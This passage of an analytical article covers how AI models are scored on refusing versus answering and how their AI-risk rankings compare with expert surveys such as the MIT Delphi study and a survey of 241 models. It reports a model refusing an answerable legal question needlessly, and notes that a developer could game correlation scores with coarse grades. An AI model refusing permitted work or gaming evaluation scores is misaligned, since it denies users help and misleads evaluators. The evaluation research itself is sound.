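Most of the reversal comes from which responses count as correct. Sol leads in accuracy only on the answerable half of the questions. If proper refusals also count as correct, Gemini leads by 76.8% to 68.7%, even without a penalty for errors.

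Gemini would also win if every wrong answer had the same cost. With a cost of 2, the formula gives Gemini 0.781 and Sol 0.665, a slightly wider gap than the published one, and no other single cost would put Sol ahead. Differences in cost between questions affect the size of the gap, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate by how much, because changing the costs also changes the best and worst scores used for rescaling.

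Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Luna is a better test of whether those differences matter. They answered 60.8% and 61.3% of answerable questions correctly, and refused 79.6% and 78.5% of the questions they should have refused. If every error had a cost of 2, their UtilityAUC scores would differ by only 0.005. The published scores are 0.735 for GPT-5 and 0.699 for Luna, a gap of 0.036. Most of that gap must come from which questions each model got wrong. Luna's errors evidently had higher costs, so error costs can determine which of two models with nearly equal accuracy scores higher.

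Two questions show how each model's habits can lead to errors. One asked for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands but gave no diagnosis. Gemini correctly refused to answer, while Sol recommended a drug. This question had a high cost of 14.56. On the hearsay question, Sol gave a correct definition and Gemini refused needlessly.

The value of Gemini's caution depends on how much harm a needless refusal does. Lei and colleagues varied the penalty for needless refusals from 0 to 64. The ranking of the 20 models changed little between penalties of 0.5 and 4, but substantially from 16 upwards, where Sol moved up because it rarely refused an answerable question. A company whose staff can easily take over refused questions should prefer a cautious model, but a company without such staff may not.

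The instructions matter about as much as the choice of model. A prompt told all 20 models to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. Lei and colleagues also tested four of the models without this prompt, and found that it raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13. The gap between Gemini and Sol was 0.09. Asking the models to consider the consequences of an error before answering worked less reliably. It helped DeepSeek V4 Flash more than the simpler prompt did, but barely helped Qwen3.7 Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna.

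## How firm is the expert ranking at the top?

Top-weighted measures depend mostly on the first few positions, and experts may not be able to separate the items there. Suppose the experts think the two worst of the ten hazards are equally severe. A strict list still has to put one of them first, so whoever compiles it chooses an order, perhaps alphabetical. A model that chooses the other order loses marks without having made a mistake. The table shows its score and that of a model that swaps the two mildest hazards instead.

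| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Rho | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Weighted tau, experts' ranks | 0.886 | 0.984 |
| Tau-AP | 0.778 | 0.975 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.998 |

A longer list doesn't necessarily make a measure less sensitive to a swap at the top. With 24 items, swapping the top two leaves tau at 0.993 and tau-AP at 0.913, but RBO at p = 0.7 is still 0.70, because agreement at depth 1 has 30% of the weight regardless of the list's length.

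A tie among the top three hazards can change which model is better. If hazards 1, 2 and 3 are equally severe, Model A makes no error by reversing them, but Model C makes one by ranking hazard 4 above hazard 1. Yet Model C has the higher tau-AP, 0.778 compared with 0.556 for Model A.

nDCG avoids the problem when the gains are severities, since swapping two equal severities changes nothing. But it then relies on the experts' average severities being right, and those averages have errors of their own.

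### The MIT Delphi study

The largest expert ranking of AI risks has a three-way tie at the top. Saeri and colleagues, from MIT and the University of Queensland, published it in June 2026. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Experts rated how much harm each of 24 risks might do by 2030, first if nobody took further precautions ("business as usual") and then if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

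These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Risk | Experts in that field | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
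| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. A risk's average would rise by that much if every expert moved five of their 100 percentage points up one level of harm.

Official accounts of the study order the three tied risks differently. The paper's table puts competitive dynamics second and weapons third, while the press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), reverses them. If the other 21 risks were in the same order, a model that matched the press release exactly would score 0.895 against the table on RBO at p = 0.7.

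### Three different top fives

The experts' ranking depends on which of their answers is used. When risks are ranked by their chance of causing a catastrophe, competitive dynamics falls behind weapons and power centralization, and AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) replaces false information in the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a chance of about 17% without them.

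The third ranking comes from a question about overall concern. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. The five most common choices were:

1. Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
2. Power centralization (23.5%)
3. Disinformation and influence (22.1%)
4. Loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a common set of facts (21.6%)
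5. Dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Only three of these are among the five most severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and 20th by severity. Even if all 272 experts answered this question, the gap between first and fifth place would be only about 14 people.

These differences would affect a model's score. If a model's top three risks were the same as the experts' top three by concern, its recall at k = 3 against the severity ranking would be one third, because weapons and cyberattacks is the only category in both top threes. A low score could therefore mean that the model ranked the risks by a slightly different criterion from the experts, rather than that it judges risk badly.

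The list also changes with the precautions assumed. With practical mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by 10 points to 7%, while environmental harm stays at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The only other risks still above 10% are dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization. If a prompt doesn't specify which scenario to assume, it is unclear which list the model's ranking should match.

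People already confuse the ranking by average severity with the ranking by chance of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks with the highest average severity, so it includes false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, and omits misalignment, with about 17%. Readers can compare the two rankings on MIT's interactive page *Severity Rankings*, which sorts by chance of catastrophe by default and can be switched to average severity. A chart on another page, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, uses a third measure, the chance of at least substantial harm.

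### How much of the order is noise?

The published intervals give a rough idea of how often a different panel of the same size would reverse the order of two risks. If the averages vary independently and follow a normal distribution, dangerous capabilities would rank above weapons and cyberattacks about 55% of the time. It would rank above competitive dynamics about 92% of the time, although those two intervals also overlap.

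If the true gaps equal the observed ones, separating dangerous capabilities from competitive dynamics at the usual 95% level would take about twice as many experts. Separating dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks would take about 240 times as many, or roughly 20,000 people for the weapons question alone, so in practice the experts' answers can't settle that order.

The intervals also leave out several kinds of uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the two leading risks overlap. Their scale has no category for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes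 higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If these biases affect some risks more than others, they could change the ranking as well as the risk estimates.

On severity, experts disagreed most about how probable the most extreme outcomes are. They also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which are both near the top of the list. This supports the objection to top-weighting.

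However, when experts in the same study rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, they reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts may agree most about the worst cases, but part of the gap comes from how the study defined consensus. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than half (60% in one part of the paper) had to equal it. When the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the second condition is much easier to meet at the top of the scale than in the middle.

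### Models that agree with one another

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows why using the consensus of many models to get a firmer ranking could mislead. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Kauk took the question word for word from an earlier survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

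| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers'. The models' median was twice the researchers' median, but their mean was lower, because a minority of very high answers pulled up the researchers' mean. Whether the models rated the risk higher or lower than the researchers did therefore depends on which average one uses.

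The 241 models' answers also aren't independent. Kauk argues that they probably reflect training data, including published surveys of experts, and developers' choices in aligning the models. In 18% of cases, a model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, but their estimates were no higher or lower on average. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so the consensus also depends on which models are included.

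Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely cause of such an outcome from four options. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10% and malicious use in almost none. Saeri's experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers deliberate misuse, a higher chance of catastrophe than misalignment. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a catastrophe that kills a million people by 2030 is far short of extinction. But a reference ranking built from the models' answers would put loss of control very clearly first, and nothing in Saeri's results suggests that experts see a clear first place.

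### Scoring a tie as a tie

The simplest remedy is to keep the experts' ties in the reference ranking and use a measure that can handle them. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, distinguish two meanings of a tie. Two athletes who finish together really share second place, whereas two hazards with the same average may have a true order that the experts couldn't detect.

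When a tie means the order is uncertain and one list is the reference, statisticians average the score over every way of breaking the tie. Urbano and Marrero did this for tau-AP, and Corsi and Urbano later did it for RBO. If the experts tie the top two hazards in the ten-hazard example and a model gets everything else right, the model's score is the average of a perfect score and the score for swapping the top two.

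| Measure | Tie broken in the model's favour | Tie broken against it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 1 | 0.956 | 0.978 |
| Tau-AP | 1 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.850 |

The model now gets the same score whichever hazard it puts first, but no model can reach 1 because part of each score depends on an order that nobody knows. The highest possible RBO here is 0.85, so a researcher should report that maximum next to the model's score.

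Another approach, designed for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference, adjusts for the information that ties remove. It gives 0.989 for tau (tau-b) and 0.912 for RBO. Both would rise to 1 if the model tied the same two hazards. Vigna built weighted tau on the same principle because a great many web pages share the same score. A third version of RBO treats the tied hazards as truly equal and gives 0.90.

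Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, can also inflate agreement. If the experts and the model both tie the same five hazards and a program sorts each group alphabetically, the two lists will put those hazards in the same order only because of the sorting. Corsi and Urbano found this effect in search results, where 26% of the documents in an average year were tied. In 10% of their comparisons, the RBO scores from breaking ties by document name and from breaking them at random differed by more than the usual rounding.

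Existing versions of tau, even tie-aware ones, give no credit when a model correctly calls two items equal. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to judge automatic scores for translations, compares two scoring methods on 15 pairs. Counting ties, one method gets one pair wrong and the other gets six wrong, yet these versions of tau give the two similar scores or score the worse one higher. One can instead report the share of pairs on which the model and the experts give the same verdict (higher, lower or equal).

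*Ties Matter* also found that sorting a method's scores into a few equal-width groups could greatly raise its correlation. A developer could exploit this by having a model give coarse grades, so researchers should check whether a gain disappears when the model has to give finer ones.

### Tiers and top-k probabilities

Researchers can also sort the reference ranking into tiers and ignore the order within each tier. The analysts of the OWASP list did something similar when they reported two risks as tied for first. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes close to using tiers when it names the three risks tied at 3.49 as the most severe, without ranking one above the others.

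The correlation gamma suits tiers because it ignores tied pairs. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the sum of those two numbers. With the top three hazards in one tier, Model A correctly gets a gamma of 1, and Model C gets 0.952. Henzgen and Hüllermeier's measure, which allows positions to be partly tied, is based on gamma. When experts can't separate the top items, researchers should treat the top positions as nearly tied too.

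It is hard to decide where a tier should end. The five risks in Saeri's table, ordered by chance of catastrophe, are dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons (21.0%), power centralization (18.0%), competitive dynamics (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). On the same rough assumptions as before, the probability that each risk is truly above the next is 55%, 75%, 63% and 87%. A rule that separates neighbours only when this probability reaches 95% would therefore put all five in one tier. But the probability that the first is above the last is over 99%, so the tier would hide a difference that the experts could detect.

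Top-k probabilities avoid that choice. A researcher estimates the probability that a risk is in the top three, instead of declaring it in or out. The figures below use the published intervals and consider only these five risks.

| Risk | Chance of ranking first | Chance of being in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 47% | 97% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 40% | 92% |
| Power centralization | 11% | 65% |
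| Competitive dynamics | 2% | 42% |
| False information | Under 1% | 4% |

(Including misalignment, at about 17%, would lower these figures, probably most for power centralization and competitive dynamics.)

The risk in first place is very uncertain, but two of the top three risks are less uncertain. A score that depends heavily on the first item would therefore be unreliable here, while one based on which risks are in the top three would be more reliable.

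The probabilities can replace the yes-or-no marks in recall at k. The score is then the average probability of the three risks that a model ranks highest. A model that picks dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization scores 0.85, the highest possible. Replacing power centralization with competitive dynamics lowers the score to 0.77, and replacing it with false information lowers it to 0.64. Ordinary recall would be 1 for the first set of picks and 0.67 for both of the others, although choosing competitive dynamics is a much more defensible mistake than choosing false information.

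### Resampling the experts

Resampling the experts is more exact than working from published intervals, and Saeri and colleagues have released the data needed to do it. A program draws 272 experts at random from the panel, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the averages, sorts the risks again and scores the model against the new ranking. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of scores instead of one. The share of repeats in which a risk reaches the top three estimates its top-k probability.

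The program should keep all of an expert's ratings together when it draws from the panel, because many experts rated several risks and someone who rates one highly may rate them all highly. It also helps to compare two models on the same draws. Both models' scores may vary widely, but if one model leads in 98% of the draws, its lead probably doesn't depend on who happened to be on the panel.

Agreement between experts can then serve as a benchmark for the model. It can be measured by splitting the panel at random into halves, ranking the risks separately with each half and scoring one ranking against the other. If tau-AP between the halves averages 0.6, a model that scores 0.6 against one half agrees with it about as well as another group of experts would. The model must also be scored against half-panels, because the average of a full panel is less noisy and easier to match. Some halves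 would be very small in Saeri's study, where only 34 experts rated environmental harm.

Experts in a Delphi study revise their answers after seeing the panel's, so two halves of the same panel may agree more than two separate panels would. Splitting the first-round answers avoids this, but those answers contain misunderstandings that later rounds may have cleared up. Resampling cannot reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

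### How little a short list can show

We can't learn much from even a firm reference ranking if it is short. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ranked nine AI systems by human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. Five models then judged the same 4,000 pairs of answers, and Han and Kim compared each model's ranking with the human one. Before seeing the results, they published a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8. It was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.556 to 0.722.

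| Judge | Tau | Discordant pairs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

The gap between taus of 0.889 and 0.667 comes from only four pairs of systems. Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with the voters as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range these simulated judges produced. So with nine systems, tau alone couldn't show whether a judge was consistently biased or just noisy.

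The individual verdicts were more informative. Voters clearly preferred one system in 23 pairs, and Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with them in 22. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion in 14 of the 23 and agreed with the voters in only seven. More verdicts would not necessarily have helped, because even with up to 100 per pair, Opus, Sonnet and Luna failed to settle on the voters' choice in between six and 16 of the 23 pairs.

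The human ranking is also limited because each pair of answers got only one user's vote. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all disagreed with that vote in 15.8% of the cases where all three picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The models may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice, and one vote isn't enough to tell which. Having several experts judge each item would help distinguish the two.

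Keeping only the top of a list leaves even less evidence. For a model that orders items at random, tau has a standard deviation of 0.15 on a list of 24 items, 0.27 on nine and 0.41 on five. A random order of the three worst hazards matches the experts' order one time in six. To show that a model can order the worst hazards, a researcher would need many lists, or a much larger number of serious hazards that experts can tell apart.
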